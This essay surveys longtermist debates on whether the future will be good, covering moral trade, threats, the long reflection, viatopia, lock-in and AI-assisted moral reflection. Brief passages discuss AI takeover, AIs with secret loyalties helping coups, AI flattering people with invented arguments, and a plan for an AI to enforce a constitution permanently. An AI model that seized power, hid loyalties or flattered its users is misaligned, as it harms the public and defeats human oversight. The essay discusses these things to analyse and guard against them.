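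In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), Paul Christiano argues that natural selection favours patience rather than selfishness. People who care about the distant future save more, so in time they will own more of the world. He expects that if humanity bargained successfully over its long-term wishes, the result would be perhaps ten times worse by his own standards than if he had chosen everything himself, but probably not a thousand times worse. *Should we expect the future to be good*, a paper from the Center on Long-Term Risk, disputes all three of his premises and concludes that we should be deeply uncertain. Patience can serve any aim, including the shrines. Selection for patience also takes time, and people may make the most important decisions soon.

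Even people who would eventually have agreed might never get the chance. They could die out, lose control of their future to competition, adopt a false idea too contagious to escape, or inherit a world that an earlier generation had locked in.

### How a minority could get most of what it wants

Even if most people never aim at the good, those who do can trade with the rest. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In the paper's example, Victoria cares most about animals and Paul cares most about poverty. She agrees to give 1% of her income to poverty charities if he becomes a vegetarian, and both think the trade makes the world better.

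Even opponents can trade. If Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a gun rights group and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a gun control group, their gifts will roughly cancel out, so they can agree to give the money to Oxfam instead.

The gains could be far larger in space. Suppose one group, the homesteaders, wants a thousand star systems near Earth and has no use for anything else. Another group, the expanders, wants as many happy minds as possible and doesn't care where they live. The homesteaders hold 99% of the claims to every region, and the expanders hold 1%. Each group scores an outcome from 0 to 1 by how much it gets of what it wants:

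| Arrangement | Homesteaders | Expanders |
|---|---|---|
| Each group keeps its share of every region | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Homesteaders take the nearby systems, expanders take the rest | 1 | just under 1 |

The expanders give up their 1% share of the nearby systems (about ten systems). In return they get all the rest of the roughly 10²² systems within reach, about a hundred times as much as they had. The homesteaders gain only a little, but the galaxies they give up were worth nothing to them. If the expanders are right about what is good, a group with 1% of the power has secured nearly all the possible value.

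Groups can also trade because some are more impatient than others, or more willing to accept a distant galaxy that aliens may already have settled. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could make such deals much easier by finding them and making contracts that nobody can break. That would deal with one of the two trust problems Ord describes, that Victoria can't be sure Paul isn't secretly eating bacon. It would help less with the other, that Paul might have given up meat anyway. Victoria can't check that, and even Paul may not know.

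### When trade fails

The example works because the two groups want different things. If both want every galaxy, they can gain only by finding a use of resources that suits them both. Suppose hedonists and lovers of wisdom each own half the universe. If each group uses its half separately, it achieves half of what it could with everything. They might instead fill the whole universe with minds that are both blissful and wise. If these minds are 80% as good as the best possible use by each group's standards, each group achieves 80% of its maximum instead of 50%. If the minds are only 40% as good, both groups would do better apart.

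MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the second case to be more common when each group wants one very particular thing on the largest possible scale. Similar values can even make a deal harder. Two people who each want to devote the universe to worshipping a different god have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

Timing matters too, because the same values can lead to different outcomes depending on what each side owns when bargaining begins. Suppose the homesteaders would also like to own distant galaxies as ornaments, and that having all of them would add 0.001 to their score. If they hold 99% of every region, they should still accept the deal, because they gain 0.01 nearby and lose only about 0.001 far away. But if they already own all the nearby systems, the expanders have none to trade, so the homesteaders keep 99% of the galaxies as ornaments and the expanders'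 score stays at 0.01.

Rival groups may not bargain if resources go to whoever grabs them first, because a group that can take a galaxy has no reason to trade for it, and a slower group may have nothing left to offer.

Concentrated power is also dangerous because it may leave nobody with the right values in charge. Suppose one person in a thousand would come to hold the right values and act on them. If ten people chosen at random ruled the world, the chance that they included at least one such person would be about 1%. With ten thousand rulers, it would be over 99.99%. Real rulers aren't chosen at random, and the ambition it takes to seize power probably makes the odds worse.

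A majority could also ban whatever a minority values most. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* suggests that bans on MDMA and psychedelic drugs arguably deny hedonists the best goods money can buy. The minority could offer to pay for an exemption, but the law may also prevent that deal. In 2012, a website called Repledge planned to match donations to the Republicans with donations to the Democrats and send the money to charity. The Federal Election Commission split 3–3 on the site's legal questions, and Repledge closed before making any trades.

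Even a perfect market in moral trades reflects only the values of those who take part. Ord acknowledges that a trade can make things worse by the standards of people outside it, though he thinks this is unlikely to outweigh the benefits if people of all views join in. That is less reassuring when a deal gives one party a galaxy to use as it likes, because the minds it creates there had no say. The treaty against torture would have to cover every region, and the other groups would have to be willing to give something up in return.

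### Threats

Someone who knows what you value can use it to threaten you. Suppose Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat a huge number of them unless Bob hands over some of his resources. If he gives in, he loses resources he would have used well. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the thing he most wanted to prevent happens. Either outcome is worse by his standards than if Alice had not existed.

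Threats are hard to separate from trades. Ord worries that someone who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay him to stop. He would look just like Paul, and would differ only in what he would have done without the prospect of payment. Ord thinks such threats could destroy much of the value of moral trade in some areas. He doesn't expect them to make things worse overall, because people would then stop making the offers. But Bob can't protect himself by making no offers, because Alice makes the first move.

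Bob might do better if everybody knew that he never gives in to threats. Then nobody would have a reason to threaten him, unless they had committed to it before they found out. Binding contracts make trade safer, but they also make threats more believable.

Even rare threats could do enormous damage. If people spent 1% of all resources on carrying out threats and everything else went perfectly, the future could contain 99 units of happiness for every unit of suffering, as in the earlier example. Someone who weighs the two equally would consider the loss small, but if suffering counts a hundred times as much as happiness, this future is slightly worse than extinction.

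How much trade can achieve therefore depends on both the correct moral view and whether anyone can stop the threats. MacAskill and Moorhouse reach roughly these conclusions about the chance of a mostly-great future:

| If the correct view | Threats prevented | Some threats carried out |
|---|---|---|
| limits value, adds goods and bads jointly, and weighs them about equally | Likely | Likely |
| is the same but weighs bads heavily | Likely | Unlikely |
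| limits value and adds goods and bads separately | Likely | Unlikely, and the future may be no better than extinction |
| sets no upper limit on value | Unlikely, unless other groups' aims fit with it | Unlikely, especially if bads weigh heavily |

Preventing threats helps on most of these views, so it may be very valuable even if it takes a lot of resources. Shulman and Bostrom similarly want any agreement between humans and digital minds to include measures against the efficient production of misery, even if humans have to give something up. But nobody knows how to write a rule against threats. Existing laws forbid blackmail and threats of violence but still allow some threats that could destroy value, which suggests that it's hard to define which threats to forbid.

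A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether blackmail would die out if there were moral facts for intelligent beings to discover. The reply was that many people might still not act on them. Those who do may also be at a disadvantage, because they are probably less willing to make threats. It's hard to say how likely any of this is. Researchers publish little about threats, partly because they fear giving people ideas, and MacAskill and Moorhouse haven't studied the subject closely.

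### If nobody aims at the good

The future might be good even if nobody tries to make it good for everyone. Hardly anyone in history has tried to make the whole world rich, yet it has become much richer because people who wanted wealth for themselves found they could get it by trading. In the first of Christiano's two stories about why the future might be good, people who want the best for themselves bargain with each other and create a world that is good to live in.

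Relying on self-interest works best if hedonism is true and people can tell how good an experience is by having it. Self-interested people would then all end up seeking the same wonderful experiences. But the best experiences may be possible only for minds very unlike ours, and someone who can't have an experience has no selfish reason to bring it about. Self-interest also gives people little reason to create happy strangers.

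Some things, such as knowledge, might be good in themselves and also useful. People would produce these things for their usefulness alone, but probably less of them than if they also valued them for their own sake. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that someone who loves owning books will end up with far more of them than someone who only wants to be well read.

Economists have a more precise argument for leaving things to self-interest. According to the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics, competitive markets reach an efficient outcome unless something interferes, such as a monopoly or pollution that nobody pays for. An outcome is efficient if nobody could be made better off without making somebody else worse off. Total welfare can still be far lower than it could be, because an outcome in which one person owns everything and billions are miserable can be efficient.

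A digital worker might cost its owner $100 a month to run in constant pain, or $101 to run in comfort, and do the same work either way. The owner would choose the pain to save a dollar. The worker would gladly pay the difference but has no money. This outcome is Pareto efficient even if we count the worker's welfare, because relieving the pain would leave the owner a dollar worse off.

The usual answer is to redistribute wealth first and then let the market work. Under stronger assumptions, a second theorem shows that this can lead to any efficient outcome, including the best one. But then how good the outcome is depends mostly on the redistribution. Somebody has to choose that redistribution for the sake of those who have nothing, so this approach still needs somebody to aim at the good.

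Digital minds might earn their own money. *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* expects AIs to seek legal rights, get jobs and trade their labour for property. That would help the worker in pain, as long as competition from copies left it any money to spare. It wouldn't help a simulated animal, which has nothing to sell, or minds that don't exist yet. An investor might create a mind that will earn back its cost, but not one that would simply enjoy being alive. On the total view, minds like that could account for most of a future's potential value.

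Somebody else could pay for digital workers' comfort. If comfort adds 1% to the cost of running a digital worker, altruists with about 1% of the world's income could buy it for all of them. Christiano thinks altruists could create most of the future's value even if they controlled only 1% of its resources. But once owners knew that altruists would pay to end workers' pain, some would start causing it to collect the money. A law against causing pain would stop them, but the people who profit from cheap workers would have to be persuaded to pass it.

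## A pause to reflect before the future is settled

People who divide the galaxies by agreement will do so according to what they want at the time, which may not be worth wanting. In the last of the nine futures, ten billion people live on or near Earth, with no poverty and almost no danger of extinction. They could settle other stars, but they are waiting because they are still arguing about what to do there.

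MacAskill called this pause the long reflection in two 2018 interviews. The forum writer MichaelA collected these and other early statements in *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020). MacAskill started from Aristotle, who spent his life thinking about ethics and still defended slavery. We probably make mistakes just as bad, and settling the universe could spread them everywhere. MacAskill proposed that people first cut the risk of extinction to almost nothing. Perhaps ten billion of them would then spend 10,000 years working out what is valuable. In the other interview he suggested a million years. In a future of a billion years, 10,000 years is the same share as seven hours of an eighty-year life.

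*What is existential security?* summarises Ord's strategy for humanity, which has three phases. The first is to make the risk of catastrophe low and keep it low, the second is the long reflection, and the third is to achieve humanity's potential. Ord guesses that the reflection would take centuries or more and compares it with the Renaissance. Ordinary life and most kinds of progress would continue. People would need enough confidence in the broad shape of their aims before each irreversible step, but they could act without a final answer.

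MacAskill thought it would be reckless to tell a powerful AI to work out what is right and then do it, although he has some sympathy for moral realism. He would rather have AIs supply arguments, and perhaps new moral experiences, while humans make the judgments. The reflection might also end without agreement, and part of civilisation might then pursue art and flourishing while another part pursued pure bliss.

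### From the long reflection to viatopia

MacAskill's *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) generalises the idea of a long reflection. A viatopia is a stage from which society is well placed to reach a near-best future, even if nobody in it yet knows what that future would be like. Similarly, lost hikers who don't know where they should end up still know that it helps to climb to higher ground and look around. The long reflection is one proposal for what a viatopia would look like.

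MacAskill contrasts this with two other attitudes. Utopians decide what the ideal society is and aim for it, and their descendants have usually been appalled by the result. "Protopians", a word from the futurist Kevin Kelly, solve the most urgent problems one at a time without any larger plan. Karl Popper had earlier defended much the same approach, which he called "piecemeal engineering". MacAskill sees a lot in its favour but thinks it fails when many huge problems arrive at once. For example, people can't use it to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to gain time for wiser decisions.

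He names these features of a viatopia, and calls the list provisional:

| Useful whatever people are aiming for | Helps a society choose well |
|---|---|
| Material abundance | Many possible futures are still open |
| Scientific knowledge and technology | People can reflect on their values and want to |
| The ability to avoid war and other destructive competition | Better arguments tend to win public debates |
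| The ability to gain from trade | Decisions give people as much as possible of what they value |
| Very low risk of catastrophe | Nobody can easily overturn these arrangements |

The left-hand column adapts John Rawls's idea of primary goods, which are things a rational person wants whatever else they want. But things that are useful for almost any purpose are also useful for bad ones. A dictator would want abundance and technology too, and someone with a suffering-focused view might prefer a civilisation too poor to fill space with minds. So most of viatopia's appeal has to come from the right-hand column, and nobody yet knows how to arrange a worldwide debate that would be decided by the better arguments.

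### How choices made this century could last

Pausing is worthwhile mainly if later generations couldn't undo our mistakes, and MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that they might not be able to. He borrows a definition of lock-in from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of civilisation becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run form is notably uncertain before that time and much less uncertain afterwards. A feature can be locked in even if it could still be changed, as when a ruler is able to give up power but never does.

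AI could make laws permanent. Suppose one government dominates the world and wants its constitution to last for ever. It could proceed like this:

1. Train an AI to understand the constitution and to want to enforce it.
2. Give that AI control of the robots that do the work of police and soldiers.
3. Store copies of it in many places, so that no accident destroys them all.
4. Restart the original from time to time to check that later versions haven't drifted from its goals.

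MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask them what the US Constitution means. Two countries could enforce a treaty the same way if each could inspect the other's AIs.

A digital ruler would never have to die. If Stalin could have uploaded his mind, he could have filled the Politburo and the army with copies of himself. Rulers could also design subjects who approve of them, so they wouldn't need secret police. Even a free society might accidentally fix its values in place. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances because older scientists die and younger ones have better ideas. If moral progress works the same way, parents who choose their children's values could end it. And if people can edit their own beliefs, a zealot might choose never to doubt again.

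Space settlement could make the distribution of wealth permanent. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and every reachable galaxy beyond it. If a star system is much easier to defend than to conquer, its first owners could keep it indefinitely. Auctioning galaxies might not be fairer than giving them to whoever arrives first, since they would go to whoever was richest when the ships left.

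### Doubts that anything lasts so long

Almost nothing people have done has shaped history for long, so a sceptic will expect the effects of our choices to fade. If a regime has a 10% chance of losing power in each decade, its chance of lasting a thousand years is about one in 38,000.

MacAskill answers that the risk of losing power may fall over time. Leaders who are secure for ten years can use that time to make themselves secure for twenty more, and then for forty. He calls this lock-in escape velocity. If the chance of losing power is 10% in the first ten years, 5% in the next twenty, 2.5% in the next forty and so on, the regime has about an 81% chance of lasting forever.

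The dispute therefore depends on whether the danger keeps shrinking, and MacAskill gives some reasons to expect that it will. New technology has often undermined the people in charge, but eventually there may be nothing important left to invent. Better forecasting would prevent many blunders, and a single world power would have no rivals. He compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably and then stays in one slot. The comparison shows that a long period of change can end, but not that this one will end soon. An AI enforcing a constitution would also meet situations the constitution's writers never imagined, and might have to supervise newer AIs much smarter than itself.

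Even if an effect lasts, we may be unable to tell in advance whether it will be good. MacAskill replies that people who want to prevent an AI takeover already make such judgments. An AI that overthrew humanity would probably build a civilisation, he argues, so they must think a human one would be better. This is a good reply to them, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks we can't predict how good either civilisation would be. MacAskill is uncertain too, but he expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the future might be, mostly through things other than extinction or AI takeover.

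### Who would enforce the pause

Hanson thinks the long reflection would require an alarming amount of control. In a passage reproduced in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, he says that many small, correlated choices add up within a few decades to changes that are too hard to reverse. Cars reshaped cities, for example, though no government decided that they should. He thinks preventing such changes for centuries would take global coordination "vastly stronger and more intrusive" than preventing a nuclear war. One of MichaelA's readers likewise thought that only a totalitarian world government could do it.

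MichaelA replied that people would only have to prevent actions that might be major, irreversible mistakes. That would work for launching a fleet of starships, but not for the changes Hanson describes, which each start small. *For A Deep Reflection* defends a looser version, saying that Ord never meant an exact plan and that nobody could freeze progress for a thousand years. The aim is to stop private actors from transforming the universe before anyone has thought about it. A ban on claiming other stars would be far less intrusive than a ban on social change, but by the time people lifted it, their values would have drifted in ways nobody chose.

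Even this ban needs someone strong enough to enforce it, so keeping options open means locking something in. Ord considers the principle that the only thing we should lock in is "the minimisation of lock-in", but suggests softening it. People could require a large supermajority for irreversible steps, as many constitutions do for amendments. That would make a mistaken rule easier to correct, but the enforcers might still keep their power for themselves.

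MacAskill would start with a much shorter pause. In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, he imagines the country that leads in AI pausing development for a month. Its leaders might then see that they needed another month, and then several more. Or the country might invite every other country to a one-month convention on how to govern the world after human-level AI, and the delegates might adopt a constitution that lasted only a year. Each extension would be easier to agree to than a long pause at the start, and people would know more each time they decided. But as MacAskill recognises, this is the same process as lock-in escape velocity, used for a better purpose. Whoever extends the pause also extends any special powers they hold during it, so it matters a great deal who votes on the extensions.

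People might also use the time badly. The interviewer Arden Koehler asked Ord whether the long reflection would just look like politics. Ord agreed that political debate is now very poor and said people would have to try very hard to do better. *The Long (Self-)Correction* objects that more time to think wouldn't by itself fix many human flaws.

Lukas Gloor, who co-wrote the paper on astronomical suffering, argues that by the time careful, modest altruists are in control and can settle the moral questions we left them, most of the dreadful futures have already been avoided. He expects most future suffering to come from cases where events pass a point of no return and such people never get to decide. The possibility of a long reflection therefore shouldn't give much comfort to someone focused on reducing suffering.

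### What waiting would cost

On the total view, even a long delay loses very little value once civilisation is safe, as Bostrom argued. Ord agrees in *The Precipice*, and he later estimated that a 10,000-year pause would lose only two parts in a million of the reachable universe.

Safety matters far more. With a one-in-10,000 chance of extinction each year, a civilisation would have only a 37% chance of surviving a pause of 10,000 years. To have a 99% chance, it would need to cut the annual risk to about one in a million. That is why Ord and MacAskill both put safety first. A pause would also give up the protection that settling other stars might offer against disasters that could destroy a single planet.

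Delay matters more on a person-affecting view, because people who die before the pause ends gain nothing from a better use of distant galaxies. They could accept a pause on settling space if medicine kept improving, but a pause in AI might delay a cure they need.

### Whether AI could do the reflecting

If AI can do a century of thinking in a few weeks, the pause might be short. Some researchers now suggest that months would be enough, whereas MacAskill mentioned 10,000 years in 2018. In *How long is the long reflection?*, Torges (2026) argues that expecting a short pause confuses two kinds of reflection. AI can greatly speed up learning, which means forming more accurate beliefs, but what Torges calls becoming, or changing what you value, happens at a human pace.

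Suppose an AI simulates you thinking for a thousand years and reports that you would come to care most about making a certain kind of crystal. You still don't care about crystals, because you haven't gone through the thousand years that changed the simulated person. The AI could also have simulated a different kind of reflection and got another answer, and you would have to choose which answer to trust. Handing the decision to an AI doesn't avoid this, because you would first have to choose whether it should serve your present values, your predicted values or the moral truth. Torges allows an exception if there are moral facts and anyone who grasps them feels overwhelmingly moved to act on them, since learning those facts would then be enough to change what you care about.

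He is right that hearing about your future values doesn't give them to you. But some people already want, above all, to do what is right, whatever that is. They could follow advice they don't yet feel moved by, as a patient takes a medicine without understanding how it works. Torges's essay, which Forethought published, ends with a reason for them to hesitate. Our wiser selves might want a world we would find extremely alien, and we would have to live in it with our current values.

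Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, takes the opposite side. He wants people to hand most high-stakes decisions to aligned, well-tested AIs that think about moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result. The handoff would be safer if people could tell good moral reasoning from a persuasive imitation.

In a 2026 online discussion where Moorhouse answered questions, one participant warned that AI could be much worse at philosophy than at technology, because it learns from huge amounts of data or from quick, easy feedback, and philosophy offers neither. It might even set philosophy back by flattering people and inventing plausible arguments for their bad ideas. Another replied that science has to wait for experiments while philosophy needs only thought, so AI might speed up philosophy more. AI might therefore produce a lot of philosophy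 quickly, but people would still need a way to check whether it is good. Moorhouse agreed that moral reasoning is harder to train because people disagree about what counts as doing it well.

The two also disagreed in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* about when to pause. The first wanted an international pause now, partly to make AIs better philosophers before they become powerful. The second thought a pause in two years might do ten times as much good, because AIs could help more by then. The first replied that one pause could make the next easier to arrange.

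Moral understanding may also come from living in different ways, which is why Mill valued variety. If so, a civilisation that stopped experimenting to think would learn less than one that continued. Ord's version leaves room for experiments, since most of life would go on and people could try new communities, or even new kinds of mind, within the Solar System. But some experiments are irreversible for those who take part. Someone who edits their own values may not want the old ones back, and if a new kind of mind turns out to be miserable, the experiment has already harmed it.

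### Aiming for the best or improving what we have

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to be guided by a distant ideal. In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), Gerald Gaus imagines societies as points on a landscape where height stands for justice. The nearest hill may lie in the opposite direction from the highest mountain, so people sometimes have to choose between making their society more just in the near term and moving towards the ideal.

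A reader raised a similar objection with Moorhouse in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves say that people will probably miss the best futures even if they aim for them. The reader suggested that it might therefore be wiser to think of society as a ship already at sea, and improve it so that it reliably moves into better waters, than to set a course for one small island.

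The strength of this objection depends on how good a society local improvement would reach. Suppose local improvement has a 90% chance of leading to a society worth 0.3, and aiming for the ideal has a 20% chance of leading to one worth 0.9. If either plan fails, the result is worth 0.05. Local improvement then has the higher expected value, at 0.275 against 0.22. But on a linear view, the society reached by local improvement might be worth only 0.001, and failure almost nothing. Aiming for the ideal is then 200 times better. The reader accepts that most plausible moral views are fussy in this way, so the objection has to be that we shouldn't risk so much on a plan that will probably fail.

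Moorhouse largely agreed. He recommends asking whether an action makes great futures more likely, but only as a rule of thumb. He doesn't think anyone should do whatever makes a great future most likely, which might mean giving one group all the power and hoping it chose well. He added that the plan with the highest expected value isn't necessarily the right one. He hopes that in practice both approaches will lead to similar actions, such as preventing extreme concentrations of power.

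That hope seems reasonable for concentrated power, and viatopia is already more like a better ship than an island. But the two approaches can conflict. Someone who looks only for the nearest improvement may want AI to cure diseases as soon as possible, while someone worried about lock-in may want to slow AI down.

### Steps that people could take now

MacAskill lists practical proposals in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) and expects many to be misguided or even harmful. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* says many may achieve nothing, but the proposals overall should help on average if choices made this century persist.

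MacAskill lists preventing autocracy first. A would-be dictator normally needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, but AI could replace them, whether it is openly loyal to one leader or has secret loyalties. Governments could guard against this by requiring AIs to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, testing them for secret loyalties, and buying military AI from several suppliers. Widely available AI advisers could help citizens defend their rights, and communication tools that are hard to censor could help people who already live under dictators. He also wants democracies other than the United States to build more of the world's advanced chips, so that no single country controls AI.

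Rules for space are meant to stop a temporary lead from becoming permanent. A country that captured most of the Sun's energy could outgrow all the others without using force. Governments could agree to delay large-scale mining and settlement, perhaps under rules that take effect only once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. New treaties could also require international agreement before anyone travels beyond the Solar System. MacAskill thinks such a clause might meet little resistance now, while almost nobody expects to need it. But Moorhouse doesn't expect binding space treaties to hold, and has more hope for other kinds of policy.

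Temporary commitments would make people reconsider decisions they weren't yet wise enough to make permanently. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should expire after 19 years. The countries that founded Intelsat, the first global satellite communications network, began with interim agreements. They started negotiating permanent ones five years later, and these took effect four years after that. Knowing that the first terms would end helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. A law could also expire after a set amount of computing rather than a number of years, since a mind running a thousand times faster than ours would experience a 20-year law as lasting 20,000 years. However, letting a commitment expire doesn't undo irreversible actions taken under it, such as launching a spacecraft that can't be called back.

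A slower transition to advanced AI would put off many of these decisions at once. Each country fears that its rivals will race ahead if it slows down, so MacAskill suggests that the leading country promise to share power and wealth. A guaranteed 80% of an enormous gain is surely better for a country than an 80% chance of all of it. The United States and China could also pledge to limit how many power stations or chips they build each year. Each could check whether the other was complying before renewing its own pledge.

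Rights for digital minds could help with this as well as protect the minds. If AIs owned themselves, companies would have to pay them, which would make AI research more expensive and so slow it down. AIs that people treated well would also have less reason to seize power. But countries that ignored the rules would gain an advantage, and it would be very hard to check who was complying. MacAskill suggests making the first decisions about AI rights explicitly temporary, because we know so little about what we owe these minds. That is sensible for rights over land or votes, but a temporary right not to be deleted would give a mind little security.

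## Comparing the futures and estimating whether the balance is good

Temporary laws and treaties can steer a civilisation, but people with different moral views would steer it towards different futures. The table below shows how the futures in the earlier sections rate under five moral outlooks. The hedonist, objective-list and critical-level outlooks add up the value of lives without an upper limit. The suffering-focused outlook gives suffering so much weight that happiness hardly counts. People with the human-continuity outlook think, as Johann Frick does, that humanity is worth preserving for its own sake.

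| Future | Hedonist total view | Objective-list view | Critical-level view | Suffering-focused view | Human-continuity view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense utopia | Good but tiny | Good but tiny | Good but tiny | Acceptable, as suffering is rare | Very good |
| Lives far beyond the human range | Very good | Very good | Very good | Acceptable if nobody is in agony | Good if humans grow into them gradually |
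| Crowded em economy | Good if ems are even mildly happy | Mediocre | Bad if lives are short or barely good | Bad unless ems rarely suffer | Mixed, as ems may count as human |
| Hedonium | Best possible | Almost worthless | Excellent as one lasting mind, bad as many brief ones | Harmless | A terrible loss |
| Unconscious successors | Worthless | Almost worthless | Worthless | Harmless | A terrible loss |
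| Conscious successors with alien values | Good if they are happy | Good if their lives are rich | Good if their lives are long and happy | Depends on how much they suffer | A loss, however happy they are |
| Contented workers whom somebody owns | Good if they are truly happy | Poor, as they lack autonomy | Bad if owners soon delete them | Acceptable if the contentment is real | Good for the humans |
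| More suffering than happiness | Horrific | Horrific | Horrific | Horrific | Horrific |
| Universe divided by agreement | Very good if hedonists get a large share | Very good if varied groups get a large share | Very good if long, happy lives get a large share | Bad if anyone carries out threats | Good, as humans keep a place |
| Long pause to reflect | Tiny, but a promising start | Tiny, but a promising start | Tiny, but a promising start | Fairly safe until it ends | Very good |

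Everyone condemns a future with more suffering than happiness. Unconscious successors are the next most widely condemned, since the best anyone can say for them is that they don't suffer. Nobody condemns common-sense utopia or the long pause, although people who add up lives across the universe think both are far too small to be the final outcome.

The sharpest disagreement is over hedonium, and more evidence wouldn't settle it. Hedonists and objective-list theorists can agree about exactly what a universe full of hedonium would be like and still disagree about what makes a life good. Evidence would help more with the owned workers, because people disagree partly about whether those workers would really be happy. People who agree about how the ems feel still disagree about the em economy, because they have different views on how good a life has to be before adding it improves the world.

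It can also be hard to say where the zero point between good and bad experience is. In *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, Anthis (2022) imagines an AI that covers the universe with minds that feel a little pleasure and a little boredom. A small difference in where someone places the zero point decides whether they judge that universe to be enormously good or enormously bad.

### The case for a positive balance

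Someone who has settled on a moral view still needs to know which futures are likely. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018), Brauner and Grosse-Holz ask whether preventing human extinction does more good than harm. They add up welfare much as the total view does, and assume that almost all future beings will live in civilisations that have settled space. They conclude that the expected value of settling space is positive on most welfare-focused views, though not an overwhelming majority of them, and negative only on views that give fairly strong priority to preventing suffering.

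Anthis, who co-founded the Sentience Institute, thinks they left out many of the relevant arguments. He lists arguments on both sides, scores the strength of each, and combines the scores in several ways. The total is highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40% of the time, weakly positive 30% of the time, and almost never highly positive. He asks readers to treat these numbers with great caution. They are only one person's judgments, so the arguments matter more than the totals.

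### What the historical record suggests

The simplest forecast is that the future will be like the present, only bigger. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think most human lives are worth living, but humans are a small minority. For every person there are three or four farmed land animals, about 13 farmed fish, and at least 100 million insects and spiders. Their model of this world spreading through space gives a positive total if each animal counts in proportion to its number of neurons, and a negative one if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. An animal with a millionth as many neurons as a human counts as a millionth of a human by the first rule and a thousandth by the second. So whether this future would be good overall depends on how much each animal counts, and nobody knows how to decide that.

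Trends look more encouraging than the present total. People live longer than they used to, are less likely to die violently and care about more of their fellow humans. But Anthis points out that most of this progress has benefited a narrow range of beings, and that Americans' reported happiness has barely changed since 1972. Someone extrapolating moral progress from the abolition of slavery would not have predicted factory farming. History is good evidence that people improve life for those they care about, but much weaker evidence of how minds they don't yet care about will fare, and those could be most of the minds that will ever exist.

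Kruus (2025), in *Axiological Cluelessness*, grants for the sake of argument that welfare and morality have improved, but doubts that anyone can project those trends into the distant future. Philip Tetlock tested experts' political and economic forecasts for 20 years and found that their accuracy fell towards chance about five years out. Philosophers who multiply the number of future lives by their average welfare are implicitly forecasting that welfare for 100 million years or more. Kruus calculates that if we know nothing about whether the future will be good or bad, some global health charities are more cost-effective than preventing extinction.

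Tetlock's results are a strong reason not to extrapolate a trend over a million years. They count less against a general argument about what powerful beings will want, since that argument doesn't require predicting any particular event. But nobody has ever been able to check such an argument against the facts.

### Good intentions and growing power

Brauner and Grosse-Holz rely more on an argument of that kind. Future agents might want what we would want after careful reflection, things we consider neutral, or exactly what we consider bad. The first two seem likely, but the third doesn't, because there are so many possible things to want that values drifting at random would almost never end up the exact opposite of ours. So when future agents deliberately spend resources on something we would care about, we should expect them to be trying to make it better far more often than worse.

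This seems right, but it covers only what agents do on purpose. Farmed chickens suffer even though farmers have nothing against them. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that side effects like this could outweigh the intended good. They hope that at least some people will build minds for the sake of those minds' happiness, since a mind designed for happiness should produce much more welfare per unit of resources than a mind designed for work would gain or lose by accident. Their argument depends on somebody building such minds, and on suffering not having too much extra weight relative to happiness.

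The case for expecting a good balance also depends on good things being about as easy to make as bad ones. Anthis uses the term "complexity asymmetry" for the worry that good things are harder to make. If value is the product of several components, a civilisation that aimed at the good but missed one component might create very little value, while any suffering it caused by accident would still be fully bad, because pain is bad on its own. Hedonists needn't worry about this, because pleasure is as simple as pain. People who think value is complicated have to be more pessimistic than they may realise, because the belief that makes hedonium look empty to them also implies that good futures are harder to reach.

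More powerful technology helps people get what they want, whether that is good or bad. If nothing else changes, this increases the good and the bad in proportion. If a civilisation creates three units of happiness for every two of suffering, then a thousand times as much power gives it 3,000 and 2,000, and happiness still outweighs suffering by the same ratio. Power improves the ratio when it makes it easier to be kind. For example, more injured strangers get help when people can call an ambulance instead of carrying them home. Power worsens the ratio when it gives people new ways to use others, as it did with factory farming.

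Much therefore depends on whether the beings who can suffer also have power. Anthis expects that if they do, they will mostly protect themselves by cooperating or by leaving situations they dislike. If most of them are small, strange minds with nothing to trade, cooperation among the powerful won't help them much. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a summary of a paper about existential risk, doubts that the future could contain huge numbers of bad lives, because beings who preferred not to go on living could choose to stop. But a simulated animal wouldn't have that choice, and neither would a worker whose owner had designed it never to consider the idea.

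### Whether later generations could change course

Someone unsure whether the future will be good on balance might say we should survive first and decide later. If our descendants learn that settling space would be bad, they can choose not to do it, whereas extinction can't be reversed. This gives survival what economists call option value.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz think option value is real but fairly small. To decide against settling space, our descendants would need better information than ours, good values, the willingness to give up an enormous economic opportunity, and enough coordination to stop every group from leaving. People like that would probably have settled space decently anyway. Suppose there is a 10% chance that kind and careful people would discover that even their version of settlement was slightly bad, worth −0.2. Staying home would avoid an expected loss of 0.02. Suppose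 there is also a 10% chance that cruel rulers would create a future worth −1. They won't stay home, so the expected loss of 0.1 remains. In one of Brauner and Grosse-Holz's models, where the value of the future probably lies between −0.9 and 0.9, option value adds 0.07.

Anthis goes further and calls the argument circular. People who doubt that the future is good do so because they expect humanity to use its options badly, so the prospect of having options can't reassure them. Survival also closes some options, because nobody can call back self-copying spacecraft once they have spread. Both sides therefore agree that option value is a weak argument for survival, which is a good reason to stop using it as the main one.

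### What would happen without us

If something else would take humanity's place, it also makes more sense to compare our future with what would replace it than to ask only whether ours would be good overall. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that other civilisations would probably share fewer of our considered values than our own descendants would. That gives even a pessimist some reason to want humanity to survive.

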